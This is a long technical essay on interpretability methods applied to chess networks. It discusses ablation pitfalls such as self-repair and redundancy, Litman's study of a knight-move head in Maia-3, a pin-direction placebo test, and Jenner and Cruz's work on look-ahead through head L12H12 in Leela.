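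Rushing and Nanda found the same kind of self-repair after removing individual heads. They define its size as the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so no standard correction can be applied to a sweep.

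Self-repair can also cause heads to be ranked in the wrong order. If a head contributes 2 logits and the network repairs 70% of that, its measured effect is 0.6 logits, which ranks it below a head that contributes 1 logit and gets no repair. These measurements come from language models, so the 70% figure may not apply to Leela or Maia-3, but the same check is necessary there.

Removing a single component can also exaggerate its role in a sacrifice. Some early components supply information that nearly every move requires, such as which pieces stand where, so removing one may ruin the score of the sacrifice and of most other moves. GPT-2's first feed-forward layer is a known example of such a component. Zhang and Nanda set it aside because it strongly affects the output whatever the task.

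Chains of components inflate the total in another way. If head A passes a fact to B, and B passes it to C, removing any one of them lowers the move's support by the full 3 logits. The absolute effects then add up to 9, although the whole chain contributes only 3. All three heads are necessary, so an effective number of 3 is a fair count, but this doesn't mean each head supplies a third of the support. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to see how such components are connected. This variant of activation patching sends the replaced activation to only one chosen later component, while the rest of the network receives the original.

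Finally, the replacement itself can exaggerate a part's importance. It may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so that later layers fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Zhang and Nanda saw signs of this when they corrupted inputs with random noise. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When one name was swapped for another, the heads kept this pattern but attended to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. In a separate test of factual recall, noise made the feed-forward layers near the middle of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important at their peak as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the higher figure is false, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Still, an edited chess position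 that could occur in a game is a safer corruption than random noise.

### Joint ablation, restoration and held-out positions

Removing components together can expose redundancy. If $e_{AB}$ is the effect of removing heads A and B at the same time, their interaction is

$$J = e_{AB} - e_A - e_B$$

For two redundant heads, this is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. For two links in a chain, it is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, and for heads that contribute independently, it is zero. Testing every pair takes 8,128 joint removals per position in Maia-3 23M and 64,620 in Leela T82, and it still misses a fact that any one of three heads can supply, so the experimenter has to choose promising groups. One way is to remove the leading head and repeat the sweep, looking for heads whose effects have grown. Another is to hold all later components at their original outputs so they can't react, which shows what the removed head contributed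 directly.

The effect of restoring several parts together should not be credited to the individual parts. Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring feed-forward layers at once and compared the result with the sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring the layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum, and up to 75% higher in the cases they plotted. A researcher who used only this method would see a strong concentration around a few layers, even though no single layer stood out much. To judge whether a group of attention heads has an unusually large effect, the experimenter can compare it with random groups of the same size from the same layers.

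Removal shows that a group is necessary, but a claim that a tactic is localised also implies that the group can do most of the work. To test this, the experimenter keeps the candidates intact in the clean position and replaces the outputs of all other components with those from the corrupted position. If *m* is the chosen measure, the fraction of the effect that survives is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{candidates only}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

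Suppose the log-odds of Morphy's queen move are 3 in the clean position and −5 in the corrupted one. If they are 1 with only the candidate components intact, *F* is 6/8, or 75%. The size of the group matters as much as the fraction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.

A high *F* can be misleading if the chosen group leaves out components that work against the move. Half of the supporting heads, without the opposing ones, may score as well as the whole network or better. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Comparing the full policy with the original partly addresses it by penalising changes in either direction, but this also picks up changes unrelated to the tactic. A high *F* also doesn't prove that the group is the smallest or only one that would suffice, because two different groups can both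 pass when heads are redundant.

The last precaution is to choose the candidates on one set of positions and test them on another. The size of the largest of 128 noisy effects is probably due partly to luck, so measuring it again on the same positions would overstate it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies widely between inputs, and that small changes in the data or settings can greatly change which components appear important. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the concern that a set of components may fit the examples used to find it rather than the concept under study, and proposes guarantees that the set stays the same when the examples change.

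More data helps with only part of this. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the variation caused by drawing a new batch of similar examples from the variation caused by rephrasing them. A better search method substantially reduced the first kind. The second remained because the model tended to use different components for differently worded prompts. They regard a third kind, large swings in score between examples, as mostly harmless, since extreme scores often come from how researchers define the measure. The fraction *F* has this problem when the clean and corrupted positions have almost the same score, because the denominator is then close to zero and *F* can take any value.

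For a chess network, the held-out positions should come from different games, because neighbouring positions in one game are nearly identical. The tactic should also occur on different parts of the board. When neither player can castle, reflecting a position from left to right preserves every legal move and every tactic, so Morphy's sacrifice on b8 becomes an equally good sacrifice on g8. If a head matters on one side of the board but not the other, the experimenter has found a component for sacrifices on that side only, and a different head may have the same role on the other side.

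## Checking whether a part serves the tactic or something that accompanies it

When a sweep finds a head that a tactic depends on, the head may be responding to something else the test positions share. A knight fork of king and queen, for example, is also a knight move, a check, an attack on a queen and usually the best move on the board. Removing a head that serves any one of these would lower the score of every fork in the sample. In July and August 2026, David Litman varied these features one at a time in Maia-3 5M. The original measurements held up, but his explanation of them changed completely.

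Litman did this work alone, as a first project in the field, and published it in forum posts. A single-author paper on skill levels followed in September. None of it has been peer reviewed, but the software is public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

### How the search led to one head

The search began with the logit-lens test in which 92% of knight forks reached a high score right after the attention stage of layer 5. Litman had set Maia-3 5M to imitate players rated 2700. A logit above 2.5 counted as high, a somewhat arbitrary threshold, Litman admits. A few forks crossed that threshold much earlier, some in layer 1. In one of these positions, a pawn, a bishop and a rook all guarded the forking square, and Litman suspects that early layers register well-protected squares in general.

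Layer 5 might simply be where the network settles on its best move, whatever that move is. To test this, Litman ran the network's second-best moves through the same procedure, and only 18% crossed the threshold at layer 5. This control is weak, because few second-best moves would cross there even if the layer were only settling on the best move. Deleting the enemy queen is a better test, because the knight then makes the same move with the same check but forks nothing. The network still ranked the move first in only 172 of the 500 positions, yet about 70% of the moves crossed the threshold at layer 5, so many crossed without being the best move.

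The same result cast doubt on the idea that layer 5 recognises forks. Litman completed the comparison by moving the enemy king away instead and making both changes together.

| What the knight move attacks | Moves that cross the threshold at the attention stage of layer 5 |
|---|---|
| King and queen | 92% |
| King only | 70% |
| Queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |

Among the moves that attack only the queen, about 29% crossed the threshold one layer later. Most of the pattern at layer 5 is therefore associated with the check. Litman provisionally concluded that this layer deals with forcing moves, which the opponent must answer immediately, and that the fork is the clearest example. The fixed threshold may exaggerate the differences in the table, since a move that attacks nothing usually ends with a lower logit and may not reach 2.5 in any layer.

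Within layer 5, head 5 stood out for its attention pattern. In Litman's main example, the knight's square gives 23.8% of its attention to the square where the knight will land, about 15 times what it would give if it attended to all squares equally. From the landing square, the geometric bias, which has the shape of a knight's moves, adds 3.0 to the score for the queen's square and 3.4 to the score for the king's, while the *q·k* term adds only 0.6 and 1.4.

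An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, but not whether the move depends on it. The evidence for dependence came from the ablations in layer 5, where only removing L5H5 seriously damaged the forks. The average loss was 2.94 logits, with a standard deviation of 1.27 between positions. The August write-up gives the loss as 2.78, against at most 0.14 for any other head in the layer. On these results alone, the title of an August post by Litman, *One attention head carries knight forks*, is a fair description.

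The formula for the effective number of components puts a figure on this concentration. Taking 2.78 for L5H5 and the largest possible value for the other seven heads gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(2.78 + 7 \times 0.14)^2}{2.78^2 + 7 \times 0.14^2} \approx 1.8$$

If the other seven have no effect, the number is 1. The true value for the average effects in layer 5 is somewhere in between.

The effective number can't be carried over to the whole network. If each of the other 63 heads in Maia-3 5M had an effect of 0.14, L5H5 would still be about twenty times as strong as any of them, but the effective number would be 15. In August, Litman removed every head in turn on 300 knight forks, and L5H5 was again far ahead of the rest. An equally important head in another layer is therefore unlikely, but this test doesn't establish how much many weak heads contribute together.

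### The same fork by a pawn

All these positions involved a knight move, and Litman ended the July post worried that L5H5 might serve knight moves of any kind. The pawn forks of king and queen made this more likely, because removing L5H5 hardly changed their score (+0.10 on average). A sweep of all the heads on 300 pawn forks showed no dominant head.

So in this network, knight forks and pawn forks that win the same piece depend on different heads, and pawn forks seem to depend on more of them. If Litman had mixed the two kinds in equal numbers, removing L5H5 would have lowered the average logit by about 1.3, and L5H5 would have looked like a general fork head of moderate strength.

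The pawn result and the number of positions in which the knight fork lost first place also make it unlikely that removing L5H5 simply lowers the raw logit of every move.

### Knight moves that fork nothing

Litman next looked at knight moves that attack a piece without seriously threatening it, such as a rook that can move away, which the August post calls hollow attacks. Litman removed L5H5 in 400 positions for each type of target.

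| Target of the hollow attack | Average change in the move's logit without L5H5 |
|---|---|
| Queen | +0.56 |
| Rook | +0.13 |
| Bishop | −0.01 |
| Pawn | −0.11 |

A positive number means that removing the head, L5H5, raised the move's logit, so the head had been lowering it. For hollow attacks, the head lowers the logit more when the target is more valuable. When an attack on a queen is strong, the head can raise the logit instead. In one position, a knight moves to a good central square and gains time by attacking the queen, and removing the head lowered that move's logit by 1.13. For a fork on a similar board, the drop was 2.01. These are two single positions compared with averages over 400, so they show little more than that the head can raise or lower the logit of an attack on a queen.

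In the last experiment, Litman sorted knight moves by whether they were good or bad and whether they made a new threat or were quiet. The sample left out captures, promotions, checks and blunders.

| Average change without L5H5 | Quiet move | Attacking move |
|---|---|---|
| Good move | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| Bad move | +0.78 | +0.27 |

The head supports good knight moves and suppresses bad ones. Apart from forks, it has the largest effect on bad, quiet moves, such as taking a knight away from an important central square for no reason. Litman therefore renamed it a knight move auditor, meaning a head that marks knight moves up or down according to what they achieve. On this reading, the head marks a fork of king and queen highest, but its purpose is broader than finding forks. Litman sees an echo of this in the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters differ from weaker players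 less in how deeply they calculate than in how quickly they dismiss bad moves. Litman doesn't claim that the mechanism is the same.

The numbers don't require a special response to pointless moves. Going from a bad move to a good one changes the effect by 1.08 logits if the move is quiet and by 0.94 if it attacks. Adding an attack changes the effect by 0.51 for bad moves and 0.37 for good ones. The interaction between the two is

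$$-0.67 - (-0.30) - 0.27 + 0.78 = 0.14$$

The standard errors that Litman gives for the four averages imply an error of about 0.1 for the interaction, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. The head may simply add one contribution that correlates with move quality and a smaller one for a threat. Bad quiet moves would then score lowest because they have neither.

The contribution for quality is doubtful because Litman used the network's own output to decide which moves were good. A good move was the network's first choice, and a bad one was outside its first ten choices with a probability of at most 2%. Any head that raises the probabilities of some knight moves and lowers others will tend to have raised the moves that finished first and lowered those that finished far behind, even if its effects have nothing to do with chess. Judging the moves with a conventional engine such as Stockfish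 would avoid this circularity. The comparison between quiet and attacking moves is less affected, because a program can use the board position to tell the two kinds apart.

The rules of the two experiments also seem inconsistent about queens. As Litman words them, an attack on a defended queen can count as hollow in one experiment but counts as a real threat in the other, because a queen is worth more than a knight.

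### What L5H5 might still be doing

The most important thing these controls lack is a check. Every fork in the study gives check, but Litman's four groups contain no checks, and the hollow attacks are not forcing moves either. Removing L5H5 lowers the logit of a fork by 2.78 and that of a good attacking move by only 0.67, and the check might account for most of that gap. The positions with the enemy queen deleted suggest that checks matter at layer 5, but Litman examined those with the logit lens, which shows the result of the whole attention stage, not L5H5's contribution. A simple next experiment would be to remove L5H5 and run the network on the same positions.

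Litman also has not tested whether the effect comes from the knight-shaped bias or from the *q·k* term. The shape alone doesn't show that the bias is responsible, because Litman found another bias that looks like a bishop's moves but has no relation to the point at which bishop moves appear in the network. The posts use only high skill settings and the smallest version of Maia-3, and Litman removed heads one at a time, so a backup for L5H5 could have gone unnoticed.

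In July Litman had considered a simpler description, that the head routes information along knight moves. This still fits all the later results. If L5H5 passes each square information about what is a knight's move away, later layers could use it to raise the score of a fork, recognise a real threat and lower the score of a move that achieves nothing. Those later layers would then do part of the work of judging the move, and the name "auditor" would overstate what the head does.

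The knight fork in Maia-3 5M depends heavily on one head that isn't selective for forks. Describing it as a head for knight moves in general doesn't make the fork any more distributed, but it does change what a researcher could expect from removing the head. The network would lose much of its judgement of ordinary knight moves along with its knight forks, and would still play pawn forks as before.

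### Knight forks in the larger Maia-3

No head dominates to the same extent in Maia-3 23M. How many heads a knight fork depends on at a rating of 2500 can't be read off from the 30% share that Litman found for L5H2 and L7H12, because it also matters how the rest is divided. Suppose the two have 15% each. If the other 126 heads share the remaining 70% equally, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.15^2 + 126 \times (0.70/126)^2} \approx 20$$

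If just five more heads share it, the effective number is 7. Even 20 out of 128 heads would be a fairly small part of the network, but far more than a single fork head. The two networks also can't be compared directly on these figures, because the range of 1 to 1.8 covers only one layer of the small network and the 30% covers all eight layers of the large one.

The head L2H8, whose contribution hardly changes with the rating, helps with forks by all four pieces in the study (pawns, knights, bishops and rooks). It is the best candidate so far for something common to forks by any piece. Litman suggests that L2H8 supplies a simple fact that many computations can use, such as where the valuable targets are, and that later heads do more specialised work for particular pieces. The attention patterns partly support this. L2H8 seems to connect squares holding valuable pieces that are near each other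 on diagonals. L5H2 attends along knight moves, most strongly from a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork it and another piece. L7H12 does something similar but less clearly.

Litman drew these patterns from one randomly chosen position, and the bishop-shaped bias in the small network shows that such shapes can be misleading. The paper also examines L2H8 only in forks. If the head supports quiet moves and ordinary captures as much as it supports forks, it belongs with the early components that nearly every move depends on.

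The same problem applies to L5H2 and L7H12, which could both be serving knight moves in general. Litman did not repeat the August controls on these heads, but the paper contains indirect evidence from the depth at which the network computes a move. As the rating rises from 700 to 2500, the causal centre of mass for knight forks moves 0.86 layers deeper in the 392 positions that Litman could edit in every required way. When the enemy queen is removed, the centre of mass for the same knight move to the same square moves only 0.40 layers deeper. Which heads the network uses therefore depends partly on what the knight attacks, and not only on the fact that a knight is moving.

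Some of the shift is unrelated to forks. As the rating rises, quiet moves also come to depend on deeper heads, and so do outright blunders, by 0.32 layers in the knight positions, even though the network gives blunders less and less probability. Litman therefore subtracts the shift of the best other move in the same position, which leaves knight forks with an excess of 0.51 layers. Among Lichess puzzles, the excess is 0.30 for smothered mates, in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces, 0.20 for forks in general, and indistinguishable from zero for sacrifices. For pawns, Litman could not distinguish the shift of a fork from that of a plain check. The shift seems to depend on the piece that carries out the tactic at least as much as on the tactic.

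The shift toward later layers at higher ratings surprised Litman, who had predicted the opposite at the start of the project. The logit lens showed a shift in the same direction as the ablations, with forks reaching 75% of their final logit later in the network when the rating is higher.

### Whether a fork is more than a check and an attack on the queen

A network could handle a fork as a single pattern, or it could add up a score for the check and a score for the attack on the queen. Litman expected the first, on the theory that networks tend to give rare but valuable combinations a representation of their own. The edited positions allow the same calculation as the four versions of Morphy's position. If the scores simply add up, then

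$$I = \text{fork} - \text{check only} - \text{queen only} + \text{neither}$$

should be zero. In Maia-3 5M, Litman found *I* close to zero at nearly every depth, with a rise to about 1.5 logits at the end of the network, and concluded that forks are mainly the sum of their parts.

Some of those zeros mean little, because the network hardly favours the fork before layer 5, so there is nothing yet to add up. The value at the end matters more, because the network chooses its move from the final scores. Adding 1.5 logits to a move, with all other logits fixed, multiplies its odds by about 4.5. Litman is unsure whether the rise is significant. If it is real, the network does respond specially to the combination, but only in its last steps. The middle layers could also contain a fork pattern that the lens missed because the output stage cannot read it.

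In the comments on *Watch a chess transformer think*, a forum post about the same project, Litman describes a quicker version of the test, which removes one target at a time and checks that the two scores add up to roughly the score of the fork. This version is less reliable because its result can change when the policy doesn't. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, but it adds 2 to the score of the fork and 4 to the sum of the other two. The formula for *I* has two positive and two negative terms, so a constant added to every logit cancels.

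The evidence from the larger network seems to point the other way. These are the shifts in the centre of mass between ratings 700 and 2500, in layers, as measured by Litman:

| Forking piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Sum of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

For the knight, a fork produces a larger shift than its two parts combined. Litman considers this consistent with a fork being more than the sum of its parts. For the bishop, the fork's shift is only slightly larger than the sum, and for the rook it is smaller.

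A deeper difficulty is that centres of mass aren't additive even when logits are. In a hypothetical network, a head in layer 2 adds 1 logit to every knight move at every rating. A head in layer 7 does nothing at low ratings. At high ratings it subtracts 1 logit from every knight move, but adds 1 if the move gives check and 1 if it attacks the queen.

| Knight move | Effect of the layer 2 head | Effect of the layer 7 head at a high rating | Centre of mass, low to high rating |
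|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 1 | 0 | 2 to 2 |
| Queen attack only | 1 | 0 | 2 to 2 |
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4.5 |

The contributions to the logits add up exactly, so *I* is zero. Yet the fork moves 2.5 layers deeper while its parts don't move. It is plausible that a head lowers the scores of knight moves by default and raises them for a threat, since L5H5 behaves much like this in the smaller network.

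The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different quantities in different networks. Only the result from the logits tests the question directly. Calculating *I* again on the final logits of Maia-3 23M, at several ratings, would show whether the late rise of 1.5 is general or specific to the smallest model.

### Pins and a placebo direction

Work on pins has run into a similar problem with a different network and method. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues introduced in 2024. This network also plays without search. It estimates the chance of winning as one of a series of narrow ranges, called buckets, and can score each legal move this way to find the best one.

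The study concerns absolute pins, in which the piece behind the pinned one is the king. A linear probe on the network's activations detected these pins much better than a probe given only the placement of the pieces, a probe on an untrained copy of the network, or a probe trained on random labels. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that training gave the network a representation of pins.

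To find out whether the representation has any effect, the researchers pushed the activations along a pin direction. In the usual form of this method, the direction is the difference between the average activation with a pin and the average without one:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\mu_{\text{pin}} - \mu_{\text{no pin}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pin}} - \mu_{\text{no pin}} \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the size of the push. The push changed the network's estimate of the winning chances. On its own, this result would suggest that the network uses this direction to evaluate pins.

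The researchers then built a placebo, a direction for the broader and simpler fact that a bishop, rook or queen stands on a line with the king, whether or not it pins anything. A push of the same size along this direction had a larger effect. The two directions are almost at right angles, so the placebo can't have worked by including much of the pin direction. The network's estimate evidently responds to many kinds of push, so a response to one of them is weak evidence that the network uses the concept the direction is named after. The pin direction may still have a role of its own, but the size of its effect doesn't establish that.

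The push also rarely changed the recommended move when the researchers scored the individual moves, even though it often moved the estimate into a different bucket. Any change that crosses the edge of a bucket counts as a flip, however small it is. And if a push lowers the estimate for every move by the same amount, all the estimates may change buckets while the best move stays the same. The evidence for L5H5 is stronger in this respect, because removing that head changed the network's first choice in most of the positions.

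The probe detected pins most accurately at one layer, but the push had its greatest effect at another. The same was true of a version with 9 million parameters. A researcher who used the probe's accuracy to choose where to intervene would have missed the most effective layer in both networks.

In both projects, the comparison that seemed most natural was too easy to pass. Litman first compared L5H5 with the other heads in its layer, and according to the pin study, comparing a concept with random directions can make it look more important than it is. Such comparisons show that a part matters more than an arbitrary one, but not what it is for, because an arbitrary head or direction doesn't represent a competing explanation. The knight move that forks nothing and the rook that is lined up with the king but pins nothing do test competing explanations, and a researcher has to know some chess to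 think of them.

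## Tracing how later moves support a first move in Leela

A knight that forks king and queen stands a knight's move away from both, so one attention head with a knight-shaped pattern can bring much of the relevant information to the landing square. A sacrifice has no such fixed shape. When White puts a knight on g6 and a pawn takes it, the knight move is good only because White's rook can then give mate on h4. While the network evaluates the knight move, h4 is empty and the pawn still blocks the line from h4 to the king. The network has to compute what a rook on h4 would achieve later and move the result to g6, one of the two squares that determine the knight move's score.

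Jenner and colleagues looked for this flow of information in Leela T82, and later studies of look-ahead in Leela build on their experiments. They count each player's turn as one move, so the knight sacrifice is the first move, the pawn's capture is the second, and the rook's mate is the third.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

For the knight sacrifice, the researchers used a corrupted position that differs from the original on h6. This square is between h4 and the black king on h8, so a piece there blocks the mate. They then patched one square and one layer at a time and measured how much the log-odds of the knight move fell.

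Patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 has the largest effect. The early and late results are expected, because the positions differ on h6 and the network scores the move from g6. But the architecture doesn't require the information to pass through h4. It could go straight from h6 to g6, or through any other square.

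The same sequence appears in the averages over all 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, which exclude the corrupted square and the first move's target, lowers the log-odds by an average of 0.55. This baseline is demanding because the worst square in each puzzle is chosen after the effects are measured.

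The effect varies a lot around this average. In a forum post about the paper, Jenner says the third move's square is important in a striking fraction of the puzzles, but not all. Before the team removed puzzles that the weak network could solve, the results were noisy and the effects often small. Jenner's informal impression is that the same mechanisms are much rarer in random positions.

The squares of the second move have no comparable effect, even though the pawn's capture makes the knight move a sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. If the network did not account for the capture on g6, the knight move would look like a check that loses no material.

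### One attention weight out of 4,096

The researchers next patched the output of each head in turn. Head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. Patching it lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 on average, roughly a quarter of the effect of patching the third move's square. The smaller effect probably means that other heads also carry information out of that square, or that later layers compensate for part of the loss.

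L12H12 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest is the weight for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

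To test this, they set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so a very small change had a large effect in these puzzles. The effect was smaller in the rest.

Setting the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 to zero at once did much less damage. The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because only 127 of those weights bring information to the start or target square of the first move. The rest change other squares, and the network has only two layers left in which it could pass those changes on. Still, the result shows that not every disturbance of this head spoils the move.

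The results also depend on where the opponent replies. In 17% of the puzzles, the second move lands on a different square from the first. Removing the other 4,095 weights then does more damage than removing the single weight, and patching the whole head has a much smaller effect than in the rest of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suspect that L12H12 does something different in these positions.

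Which heads matter also depends on the output. Leela both chooses a move and estimates who will win, and the two outputs share almost all of the network. L12H12 matters about equally for both. Another head, L14H3, is very important for the estimate but does not stand out for the choice of move.

### The heads that work out a later move

L12H12 can only pass on what the network has already computed about the third move. To find where that computation happens, Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in random positions and picked out heads whose patterns resemble a piece's legal moves. They found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which together make up 78 of the network's 360 heads and are spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers. They found at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because the network combines rook and bishop heads to handle queens.

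A rook head could compute the consequences of a rook landing on h4 by carrying information from h4 along the square's rank and file. The researchers tested this by blocking information from leaving the third move's target square, only in the heads that match the moving piece. They kept the weight that connects the target to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. For a rook move, this means setting 63 weights to zero in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in all. They used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move had consequences for the network to compute.

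In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. The same intervention in the heads for the other two pieces had little effect, and so did stopping the flow out of a random square. The control with other pieces is especially convincing for rook moves, because it disturbs 49 heads, while the main intervention disturbs 29.

The loss comes from removing a whole group of connections, so it doesn't show how many of the heads matter. A few rook heads might cause most of it, or all 29 might contribute a little. Jenner and colleagues also expect these heads to have simpler uses, such as registering what a rook currently attacks. They add that many heads not specialized for one piece probably also take part in look-ahead.

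### A probe modelled on the head

The probe that predicts the third move with 92% accuracy copies the way L12H12 chooses where to attend. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it assigns each square *y* a probability of being the third move's target $t_3$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left((U h_y)^{\top}(V h_{t_1}) + c\right)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at a square, *c* is a learned bias, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce *h* to 32 numbers, the size Leela's heads use. The probe's accuracy peaks after layer 12. A second probe of the same form is given the correct target square and predicts where the piece starts.

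The formula contains no geometric bias, so the probe finds the third move's square from the contents of the residual stream. This helps explain how one head could connect squares in many different geometric relations, unlike the knight heads, whose patterns follow the shape of a knight's move. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict. Other positions may have no single third move for the probe to find.

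### Longer lines and other patterns of squares

Diogo Cruz continued this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Cruz suspected that averages over all puzzles mix several kinds of processing, so he sorted the puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. Each new square gets the next number, and a repeated square keeps its number. In the knight sacrifice, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so the pattern is 112.

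| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Largest | L12H12, with an average effect of 0.73 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Smaller | None |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | Smallest | None |
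| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Same square as the first move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

L12H12 therefore dominates in only one of the four patterns. For 122 and 123, Cruz found no head with a strong effect. The processing in those puzzles may be spread over many heads, but the result would look the same if several heads could replace one another.

The order of the first three rows also holds later in the line. In a five-move line, the fifth move's square matters most when the opponent has just captured on the third move's square, as in 11223. It matters less in 11234 and hardly at all in 11233. Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves instead of learning separate ones for each number of moves ahead.

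The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the square of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, has only a small effect, and a probe predicts that square only slightly better from Leela's activations than from those of a random network. Probes can also predict the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's, but patching the squares of those moves has no significant direct effect. This is another case where the network contains information that doesn't obviously influence its choice of move.

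By removing individual attention weights, Cruz found that the head L12H12 can carry information from the fifth move's square as well as the third's. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to both the third's and the first's. A head acts only once as the network processes a position, so L12H12 can't then pass what reached the third move's square on to the first's, but a head in a later layer could. L13H3 carries some information from the third move's square to the first's in these puzzles, which would fit such a relay, but Cruz did not test whether the two heads work together.

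L12H17 also carries information from the third square to the first, but mainly in five-move lines. It matters more than L12H12 in the pattern 11231, where the player's last move returns to the first square. L12H12 has a larger role in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that don't.

The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are less clear. Patching their whole output makes a difference when the moves all land on one square, but removing only their attention weights between the moves' squares has little effect. In pattern 111 the first and third moves share a square, so no information needs to move between squares to link them. These two heads may supply some other fact about an exchange, such as which pieces attack the square.

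These descriptions are approximate. In 12334, L12H12 carries information from the third move's square, although Cruz's rule predicts the fifth move's square. Its role in 12344 is unknown. Cruz's summary links L12H17 to lines whose fourth and fifth moves land on different squares, but an appendix also lists 11222 among the puzzles that depend on it. Cruz analysed only patterns with more than 50 puzzles, which left out many of the possible seven-move lines.

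### Two candidate moves in the same position

Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead, in which a network represents future moves along one line, from search, in which it compares several lines. Their experiments cover only look-ahead. Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and has a clear continuation for both. Cruz also excluded mates and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares, which left 609 of about four million puzzles.

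Call the two lines A and B. Patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers several lines and weighs their longer-term consequences. But when two moves share nearly all the probability, the log-odds of A are approximately

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \approx z_A - z_B$$

where *z* is a move's logit. Anything that weakens B automatically strengthens A. The result is good evidence that later squares support the first move of each line, and that Leela holds information about both lines at once. It doesn't require any part of the network to compare them, because the softmax at the end does that anyway.

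L12H12 seems to process both lines in parallel. It links the third move of A to the first move of A, and does the same for B, with little sign of links between the lines. Links between the lines did appear in positions that Cruz constructed with two ways to force mate. Each group of puzzles in the patching plots has only 36 to 111 positions, and in more than half of the puzzles the two moves were not equally likely.

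### Look-ahead or stored patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that patching can't distinguish look-ahead from recognition of a familiar combination. Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 works when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4 or a bishop on d2 that can return to h6 to block the check. A network that used this pattern would depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would disrupt its choice of move even without look-ahead.

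Jenner replied that stored patterns and general calculation lie on a continuous range, and guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. For example, a pattern could apply only to these exact squares, to any mate on the h-file, or to any line that a rook can open. Jenner thinks the strongest evidence for a more general mechanism is that the same heads are involved in a wide variety of positions. In a comment on *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a critical reply to the paper, Jenner also said that the original paper's aim was to argue for a particular structure inside Leela, not to put Leela in one of two distinct categories.

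The shared heads count against the most extreme view, in which each combination has its own separate machinery. But they don't rule out stored patterns, because L12H12 could carry the results of many such patterns as easily as the results of a calculation. The commenter proposed a more direct test: train a network to predict both the best move and whether a forced mate exists, but leave one type of mate out of the second task. A network that looks ahead should still recognise that mate, since it can follow its own predicted moves to the end. Jenner expected this to work for a narrow type of mate but was less sure about a broad one, and noted that the two tasks might share most of their computation. Cruz likewise concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

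### Why L12H12 is not a sacrifice head

L12H12 is a localised part of a larger process. In some puzzles, one of its attention weights has a large effect on the move. But the information it carries comes from earlier parts of the network, probably including many of the piece-movement heads, and it is used in lines with and without mate. In some puzzles where Leela prefers another move, L12H12 still attends to the squares of the winning line. Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on puzzles of this type. L12H12 generally makes information about a later move available for choosing an earlier one, which sacrifices and several other tactics need.

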